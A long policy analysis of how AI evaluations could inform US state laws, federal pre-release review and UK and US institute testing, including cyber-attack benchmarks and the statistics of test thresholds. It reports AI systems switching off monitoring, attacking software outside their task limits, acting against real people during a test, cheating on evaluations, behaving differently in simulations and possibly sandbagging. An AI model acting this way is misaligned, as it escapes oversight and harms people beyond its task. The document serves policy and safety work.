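The developer first decides whether an event was a "critical safety incident", and officials then review its report. The laws list four kinds of incident. Three involve death, injury or the harm that defines a catastrophic risk, which investigators would establish without a benchmark.

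The remaining kind of incident is less clear. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", unless it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out the behaviour. So if a deception test catches a model deceiving its testers, the developer has no incident to report, however alarming the result. It would only have to describe the result in its risk assessments, where those cover it.

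Bonta's complaint mentions a borderline example. OpenAI reported in October that AI agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Whether that was reportable would depend on whether the agents did it deceptively and how much it added to catastrophic risk. An evaluation could help answer the second question, for instance by measuring how often the same model does this in similar circumstances.

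The deadline makes that difficult, because New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe an incident occurred, while the EU code suggests 20 business days for most evaluations. Since an unnecessary report does little harm and stays confidential, a developer in doubt should report first and test afterwards. A qualified evaluation might help officials decide which reports to follow up, but a developer should never use a low score as a reason not to report.

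### Redefining a frontier model

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It has no power to change them, so the legislature would have to act. New York's office must include any recommended changes in its yearly reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency must do the same from 2029.

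SB 53 requires the department to consider that the test for whether the law covers a model should be simple, that people outside the company should be able to verify it, and that developers should, if possible, be able to apply it before training. Benchmarks do well on outside verification, as they do for EU designation. But nobody knows a model's score before training it, while a developer can plan its training compute. This is a good reason to keep a compute threshold in the law.

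The department could still use benchmarks to check whether the compute threshold is in the right place, by running current tests on the leading models and looking for ones trained with less than 10^26 operations that do as well as those above it. Finding several would be evidence that the definition no longer picks out the frontier. This use of an evaluation would have the least effect of any in the three laws, but it is also the easiest, because the tests would need to measure only general capability, no company would gain or lose duties directly from its score, and an error would usually lead to a poor recommendation that the department could correct a year later.

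### How much is left for an evaluation to decide

A sceptic could say that these laws hardly need qualified evaluations, because compliance mostly depends on whether a company did what it promised. People can often check that directly, for example by seeing whether a document is on a website. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

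Companies also choose their own thresholds and tests. A company that disliked a qualified evaluation could leave it out of its framework, and the auditor would then have no reason to use it. The laws may also encourage vague frameworks, because a company can be penalised for breaking its framework only if the framework contains specific commitments. Each framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, but a company could presumably describe a modest approach.

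Auditors and courts have to interpret the phrases "substantially complied", "materially false" and "reasonable under the circumstances", and each can depend on whether testing was adequate. Without an agreed standard, they would have to decide that question anew in every case, with experts for each side. California's legislature found a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", yet SB 53 doesn't prescribe any common test. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures and against which standards, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

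The sceptic seems right about the disputes so far, which concern a missing document and an insecure test environment. The need for a standard will probably become clearer once Illinois auditors have to sign opinions on tests that a company ran badly. Even then, the auditors may need rules for running and recording tests before they need a qualified score.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. Congress has not pre-empted state AI laws so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In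 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these executive measures is a statute, and quotes EPIC's view that the FTC has no power to override state laws.

The most relevant bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in July 2026 and would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. A June draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who is drafting a similar state law, objected that "three years is a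 lifetime in AI".

The November elections made pre-emption of that kind less likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, is rewriting it to override only less strict state laws. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors of both parties have also asked Congress to preserve some of their authority. At the panel where Schruers and Fiefia spoke on 1 December, nobody predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

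Under Trahan's version, somebody would have to decide which state laws are stricter, and the Illinois audit would have a good chance of surviving. The Illinois agency can also designate federal rules with equivalent or stricter requirements for audits and incident reporting, and a developer that follows those rules then counts as complying with the state law to that extent. A test developer who wrote a context of use for Illinois auditors could therefore probably reuse most of it under a federal law, if federal auditors also had to check whether companies follow their own frameworks.

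## US federal review of models before release

No federal statute requires a developer to have a frontier model tested before release. The federal government reviews new models under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes a model's official status depend on a test score, which none of the state laws do.

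### What the order sets up

The order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models are covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

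The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer can also help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early and can use it to strengthen their defences. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

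The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have done so, because courts would quickly block a permit system with no basis in statute. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer cannot use it to contest a designation or to hold the NSA to a promise that a particular result will count.

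### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and the next day its staff went through the framework with leading AI companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the staff did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies were largely relying on memory. The White House does not plan to publish the framework and had not done so by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covers.

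People briefed on the framework described some of it to the press in August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the developer's employees would have limited access to the model, and detailed logs would record everyone who used it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds that officials want models as close to launch-ready as possible.

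OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and that the review was "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor a company has to release the results or disclose that a review took place, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA designated Astra or how the model scored.

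### A legal status that depends on a score

The NSA's director has clear authority to designate a model, but only for as long as the order lasts. Presidents can rescind such orders, as Trump did with his predecessor's main AI order on the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. FDA also sets and applies its own standards, but the developer of a medical tool has to persuade FDA with evidence, and FDA publishes its reasons. The NSA is responsible for its own test and doesn't have to persuade anyone else that the test is sound.

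It is unclear which models the review covers. The order refers only to cyber capability, but the framework reportedly excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. An open model could therefore score above the threshold and still not be reviewed. The exclusion covers the leading Chinese open models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen, whose developers would be unlikely to volunteer for review anyway. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a lobbyist as saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them.

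Test results also depend on how the model is configured. A launch-ready model normally refuses dangerous requests, so it could do badly on a hacking test even if it could hack well once someone bypassed its safeguards. The order does not specify whether testers should turn the safeguards off. De Mooy (2026) also warns in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that dangerous capabilities increasingly come from several models interacting, which a review of one model can miss.

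The order's focus on cyber offence is a strength, since this is the easiest of the major risks to test directly. However, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not meet the order's definition, although officials might count it among the framework's "national security risks".

The threshold is secret, and the government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know during training whether to plan for a review. De Mooy points out that US export controls, by contrast, have long used public numerical thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping the government's assessment methods classified.

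The threshold may also be hard to keep secret from the companies that use the framework, because they learn something about it from each answer on a model in development. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, and a developer's own tests closely predict the NSA's score. If the developer can choose which versions to submit, each answer can halve the range in which the threshold might lie, so seven answers would locate it to within about a point.

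A designation formally leads only to an invitation to give the government access. In practice, it could delay a product by a month and keep the company's own staff from using the product. A company can avoid this by declining to take part, so it has less reason to sandbag the test than under a compulsory scheme. Some companies might want a high score, because a completed government review could reassure customers.

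A false negative would let a model capable of serious attacks be released without government review. A false positive would delay a developer by up to 30 days. A score alone could reasonably determine whether the government opens a review, as with the benchmark for finding models below the EU's compute threshold, but not whether it prevents a release.

### Qualifying a secret test

Qualification is public by definition, which seems to rule out a classified test. But if the tasks were public, attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models on them. Such training is one reason SWE-bench Verified became unreliable.

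Secrecy also hides mistakes. OpenAI found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them, and DeepSeek-R1's strange scores stood out because Hobbhahn and colleagues had published their whole table. If the NSA's software cut off a model's long answers, the model might avoid designation and its developer would have little reason to complain.

The NSA could still publish the terms on which it uses the test. De Mooy suggests that the types of capability, the standard of evidence and the way the director decides should all be unclassified. A context of use could include the following:

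| Part of the context of use | What the public knows now | What the NSA could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "Advanced cyber capabilities" | The types of ability, such as finding unknown software flaws or breaking into a defended network |
| Model tested | Reportedly a closed model close to launch | Whether safeguards are on, and the tools, time and output limits |
| Threshold | Classified | A description of the level, or a public figure for screening |
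| Decision | Covered or not covered | The same, with a deadline and written reasons |
| Evidence that the test works | Nothing | Error rates in trials on older models, and who checked them |

The NSA can write public definitions in this field. On 16 October it published guidance with CISA and the standards agency NIST on handling incidents during AI training and testing. The guidance defines an incident in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

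Someone with a security clearance would also have to check the hidden part. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres for this, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies, because they already work under Defense Department contracts.

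This would be a limited kind of qualification. Developers could predict how the government would treat a model, but they could not run the test themselves, whereas any drug company can use a tool that FDA has qualified. They would also have to trust the assessors' judgment that the tasks were sound.

### The decisions on Fable and GPT-5.6

The government intervened most forcefully in June, before the framework existed. In the second week of that month, it banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Commerce Department imposed the ban through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export.

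*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that the letter covered Mythos as well as Fable and followed researchers' discovery that people could bypass the models' safety guardrails. The Congressional Research Service mentions only that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

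The ban applied to foreigners, but De Mooy describes a nineteen-day shutdown for every customer, presumably because Anthropic could not check each user's nationality. She adds that the government had not published its criteria or a way for the company to get its models reinstated.

The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay for the Harvard Law Review examines the theory that giving a foreigner access to a model counts as an export. The theory is difficult to support because the model's future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access alone does not count as releasing technology. The department also had no obvious category of controlled goods for the models, because in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created one for model weights.

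On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The decision was formally OpenAI's. The restricted rollout lasted two weeks, and De Mooy notes that nobody had defined when the review period began, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ended.

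There seems to be no public evidence that a standard test decided either case. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has been renamed, had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. But CAISI does not seem to have published a result that supports either restriction. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. CAISI may have advised officials privately. The order does not mention CAISI and gives its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role.

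If Mills is right about the guardrails, a benchmark of hacking ability would not have settled the Anthropic case. Officials needed to know how easily someone could bypass the safeguards, and a successful bypass is weak evidence of that unless the effort it took is also known. Suppose each day of one expert's work has a 5 per cent chance of finding a bypass. Two experts working for five days would succeed about 40 per cent of the time, while twenty experts working for five days would succeed about 99 per cent of the time. If a rule stopped every model with bypassable guardrails, the decision would then depend mostly on how many people had tried to bypass them.

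A context of use for safeguards would have to specify the attackers' skill, numbers and time. The evaluation would then have to measure how much dangerous ability the model retains after a successful bypass. The government could apply such a test to every developer. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI faced different restrictions within weeks of each other, and nobody outside the government could compare the evidence.

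### Bills on testing and oversight

The American AI Security Act would make the NSA's review a legal requirement. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Commerce Department would write the regulations. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

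Each review would last 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model without doing so if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from endless delay, but it also means that if the NSA could not answer a hard question in time, the effect would be the same as a favourable result.

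The 30-day limit would restrict which tests the NSA could use. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, and the EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so the NSA would have little time to repeat a suspicious result unless it used the extension. A laboratory study of whether a model helps people with biological work would be especially hard to fit in, so the NSA would probably rely on faster, less direct tests for weapons risks.

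The bill also requires a new review when a developer deploys a substantially modified model. If a company made six such changes a year and each review took 60 days, it would have a model under review for 360 days of the year. The regulations would therefore need a workable test of whether a modification is substantial, similar to the one the EU needs for modified models.

Under this bill, the NSA would issue recommendations, so no score would automatically block a release. A qualified evaluation could still specify which results justify a demand for changes. For cyber offence, a successful attack in a test could justify such a demand, as it could for the AI Office. There is less agreement about which results would justify one in the weapons part of the review.

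The FRONTIER Act instead puts oversight in a civilian agency. It grew out of Trahan and Obernolte's June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. That draft would have given CAISI a legal basis and $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It also defined "independent verification organizations", as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* shows. The draft's compute threshold was 10^26 operations, the same as in the state laws.

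An approach based on disclosure and audits mostly depends on developers testing their own models and on someone else being able to judge whether they did it properly. The qualified evaluation useful for this approach would be similar to the one an Illinois auditor needs.

In August, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's rewrite, still unfinished at the end of November, would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Auditors would need an agreed way to measure how much of the work the AI systems did.

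The third bill, S. 2938, is the oldest. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in 2025. It would create a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department. According to its text on congress.wiki, the purpose is to give Congress empirical data so that lawmakers can base regulation on tests. Like the qualification plan in FDA's procedure, the bill does not assume that good tests already exist. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

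All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The new Senate will have 56 Democrats, so even if they all supported a bill, it would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 required to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (80,000 Hours, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*), which is a serious obstacle because Trump opposes binding AI regulation.

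### Arguments over mandatory review

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, considers a new law unnecessary because developers could agree to share models with CAISI a few weeks before release, giving the government time to find dangers and coordinate a response. Gottheimer replies that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, and that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary system could also leave gaps if major developers decline to join or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

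The institute also fears that any government choke point will become a tool of political power. The June restrictions partly support that fear, but they happened without a mandatory review law. Critics with different politics call the current arrangement licensing under another name, including in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Keeping the review formally voluntary does not seem to limit officials' discretion much.

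De Mooy wants strict rules for the review: a maximum period, release by default when that period ends, a fixed list of possible outcomes, written reasons and an appeal to a different authority. A published context of use would support these rules by letting a developer argue that officials had tested the wrong version or drawn a conclusion the test could not justify.

Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, warned that limits on American models could slow US innovation and help Chinese rivals. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, fears that Congress could "kill the industry" if it writes the rules, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Smaller and open-source developers complain that customers may prefer government-approved models and that the largest companies will shape the rules.

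Gottheimer replies that safety checks are the right way to win the race. The fixed deadline in his bill would at least cap the delay, but his review would not stop people from downloading Chinese open models. His separate China FIREWALL Act would keep those models off federal devices but not restrict the rest of the market.

Supporters of oversight also disagree about who should run it. Trahan argues that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency where people can question it. The NSA knows real cyberattacks well and can handle classified tests, but its secrecy makes its judgements hard to check.

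A mandatory review could face a constitutional challenge. If courts treated a model or its output as protected speech, the government would probably need clear standards and prompt decisions, and would have to justify any refusal before a judge. A secret threshold would then be difficult to defend. The government could keep the test tasks classified and still show the court a published threshold, the test conditions and the test's known error rates.

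## Testing by government institutes

Two government bodies test leading AI models before release, and companies take part voluntarily. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the science and technology department. The American body, CAISI, is part of the standards agency NIST and had no permanent legal standing as of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Neither body can block a release, so their tests matter only if they change someone else's decision.

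### What the institutes can test

AISI began work in 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's work covers hacking, chemistry and biology, as well as model behavior, such as whether models would sabotage safety research.

CAISI concentrates on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with it and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing ones. Under the terms described in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), government evaluators can test a model before and after its release, including in classified settings, and staff from other agencies can join them. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, so refusals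 are less likely to hide what the model can do.

CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also has a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, which it built with the company Scale AI. The benchmark has 600 questions whose answers could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, while the best answered about two-thirds. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them, as with the NSA's classified test.

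Companies can also stop sharing their models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports in September that AISI would not get access to new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to give access. OpenAI did share at least one later model, a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A qualified test would be of limited use to an institute that could not count on access to models.

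### Who acts on the results

Government institutes usually report test results to the developer first. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, and presents such work as a way to find and fix problems. If a test goes badly, the developer decides whether to add safeguards, delay the model or release it anyway. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, whose tests seem to have had little influence on the June restrictions.

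AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but Transformer considers it more influential than CAISI. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found but none that CAISI found.

The public learns some of the results, often late. AISI published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, about two weeks after the model's launch. CAISI has published less since the June ban on publishing its assessments, although AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. Customers cannot rely on either institute to tell them on launch day whether a new model is dangerous.

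The clearest government decision based on these tests concerns security advice. After AISI reported in December that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, also warned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

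The NCSC can give this advice without anyone's permission, and nobody has to follow it. A false positive would lead some organisations to tighten their security sooner than necessary, while a false negative would leave them relying on outdated assumptions. Because the false negative is worse, the NCSC can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a regulator would need to ban a model.

Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, regulators are to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. CAISI's tests could eventually have legal consequences as a result, but a regulator would first have to specify which decision the tests would inform.

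### The 32-step network attack

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can link many hacking skills into one long attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the model starts without login details and has to reach a protected database, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains.

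In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received later, finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

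The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the older one in 3 of 10, but ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer version is better. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by the Wilson method for small samples, runs from about 11 to 60 per cent for the older version and from about 31 to 83 per cent for the newer one. The intervals overlap, so the same true success rate could explain both results. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, their results over ten attempts each would still differ by three or more successes about one time in four.

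The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later counted 3. Each success changes the estimate by ten percentage points, so a rule that depended on the exact score would be fragile.

The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of finished attempts, but it doesn't show what a model that gets stuck early could have done in later steps. AISI had this problem with "Cooling Tower", a second network that tests attacks on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

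### How many attempts a threshold needs

If a rule applied to any model that finishes The Last Ones more than half the time, the number of attempts needed to test a model would depend on how far its true success rate is from half. The table gives the number of attempts needed for an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is above half.

| True success rate | Attempts needed |
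|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 8 |
| 75 per cent | 23 |
| 60 per cent | About 160 |

Ten attempts are therefore enough for a model that nearly always succeeds, but far too few for one near the threshold. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. At the price AISI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra on a later test, an attempt that used them all would cost about $230, and 160 attempts would cost a manageable $37,000. Time could be a bigger obstacle if an institute has access to a model for only four days.

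A 50 per cent success rate is also a questionable threshold, because an attacker can try again elsewhere. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would break into at least one of five similar networks 83 per cent of the time. For security advice, a more sensible test would be whether a model can complete the attack at all, which one properly checked success would show.

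Clearing a model is harder, because ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, testers would need 59 failures in a row.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that could reduce the number of runs a test needs. It keeps running the test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the planned runs by between 57 and 97 per cent without affecting the scores. It requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, because a rare success may be what a safety test is meant to find. A threshold decision would need an extra rule, since an estimate could become stable while its uncertainty interval still includes the threshold.

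The Last Ones has no human defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. More attempts on the same network would reduce the element of chance but would not answer that question.

Scores also depend on the token limit. Mythos Preview's score was still rising at 100 million tokens, so its true ability was probably higher than the test showed. AISI sets a much lower limit of 2.5 million on its shorter tasks so that it can compare models over time, but a higher limit is better for assessing danger.

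### A harder network, solved at once

AISI expected networks without defences to become too easy, so it spent five months building a tougher network, "Zero Energy", with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a firm that does sensitive commercial research, with automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. The NCSC helped review the security design.

*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, by Mathur, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had expected no publicly available model to solve it in 2026. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate above about 78 per cent, so GPT-6.2 Astra would clear a 50 per cent threshold on this network without further runs.

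A wrongly configured router let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, a flaw that repeating the test could not reveal. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, because better tools or a human helper could improve the results. That seems right for the models' skill inside a network but doubtful for their ability to get in from outside, because the router error let them skip part of that step. AISI also left out human defenders, turned off one of Windows' main password protections, and used software that lacked the latest security fixes.

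AISI's own review missed the router error. An authority qualifying a test like this should therefore have an independent team inspect the network, and human experts try it, before any model is tested on it. AISI plans to correct the error and test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which would also help with models getting stuck early.

The speed of model progress is the larger difficulty. Models went from first solving The Last Ones to solving Zero Energy in under eight months, less than half of FDA's 19-month target for qualifying a tool. An outdated test could still show that a weaker model had reached a dangerous level. This might matter for open models, which are four to six months behind the frontier, according to Help Net Security.

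### Testing what a model chooses to do

In September AISI published the results of a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within the limits of a security task. It ran the test before the model's release, in a simulation and with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside those limits in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). With clearer instructions, such attacks happened only occasionally.

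Results like these are harder to use in a rule than a hacking score. Breaking into a network demonstrates an ability, but a model may behave differently in a simulation if it notices that the situation isn't real. AISI considers this the main limitation of its findings, and it could make the measured rate of misbehavior too high or too low. A low rate would also be weak evidence that a model is safe, because AISI based the test partly on earlier incidents and considers detecting entirely new kinds of failure an unsolved problem. The comparison between models is more useful because all three faced the same simulation, though a newer model may be better at recognizing it as one.

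AISI also reported an incident in August, when AI agents in one of its cyber tests took action against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it. Cutting off that access is safer but may lower the agents' scores, so results from before and after the change may not be comparable. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access.

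Models can also score too high by cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Automatic scoring can count a shortcut as a skill, so someone has to read the records of successful attempts before treating them as evidence.

### Joint tests between countries

A qualifying authority would want to know whether two institutes that test the same model get the same result. Several governments have worked together on testing since 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But a joint report is weaker evidence of agreement than matching scores from two teams that tested separately.

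A wider group of institutes has run three joint exercises. In the first, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested a model on two software platforms and discussed how their different methods had affected the results. Their published lessons cover how to run such tests, but not what the tests found about the model. The second, in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

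The third joint exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaking sensitive information. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, therefore already has some practice with the kind of test it might one day qualify.

The exercises mostly aimed to improve methods, so they are little help in judging how closely two institutes' scores would match. Finding out would take more attempts than institutes usually run. If one team's tools gave a model a 30 per cent success rate and another's gave it 50 per cent, each team would need about 93 attempts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

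In December 2025 the network changed its name to reflect a focus on measurement and evaluation, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Its best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), excludes the interpretation of results, as well as tests of safeguards and of agents. That limit is sensible for governments with different laws, but a context of use has to specify how results will be interpreted.

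### NIST's guidance beside a context of use

For tests of agents, the network's document refers evaluators to other guidance, including NIST's draft AI 800-2, which covers tests that software can run and score automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary advice, mainly for technical staff. It divides the work into three stages: defining the objective and choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

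These stages cover much of what a qualification package would contain, but each tester chooses its own objective and set-up, whereas a context of use fixes them for everyone. The table applies both approaches to The Last Ones, with NCSC advice as the decision.

| Stage | What AISI reported | What a context of use would add |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Whether a model can carry out a long attack on a small, undefended network | The decision: whether the NCSC should tell organisations to review their defences |
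| Running the test | Ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each | The tools, internet access, model version and stopping rule, fixed in advance |
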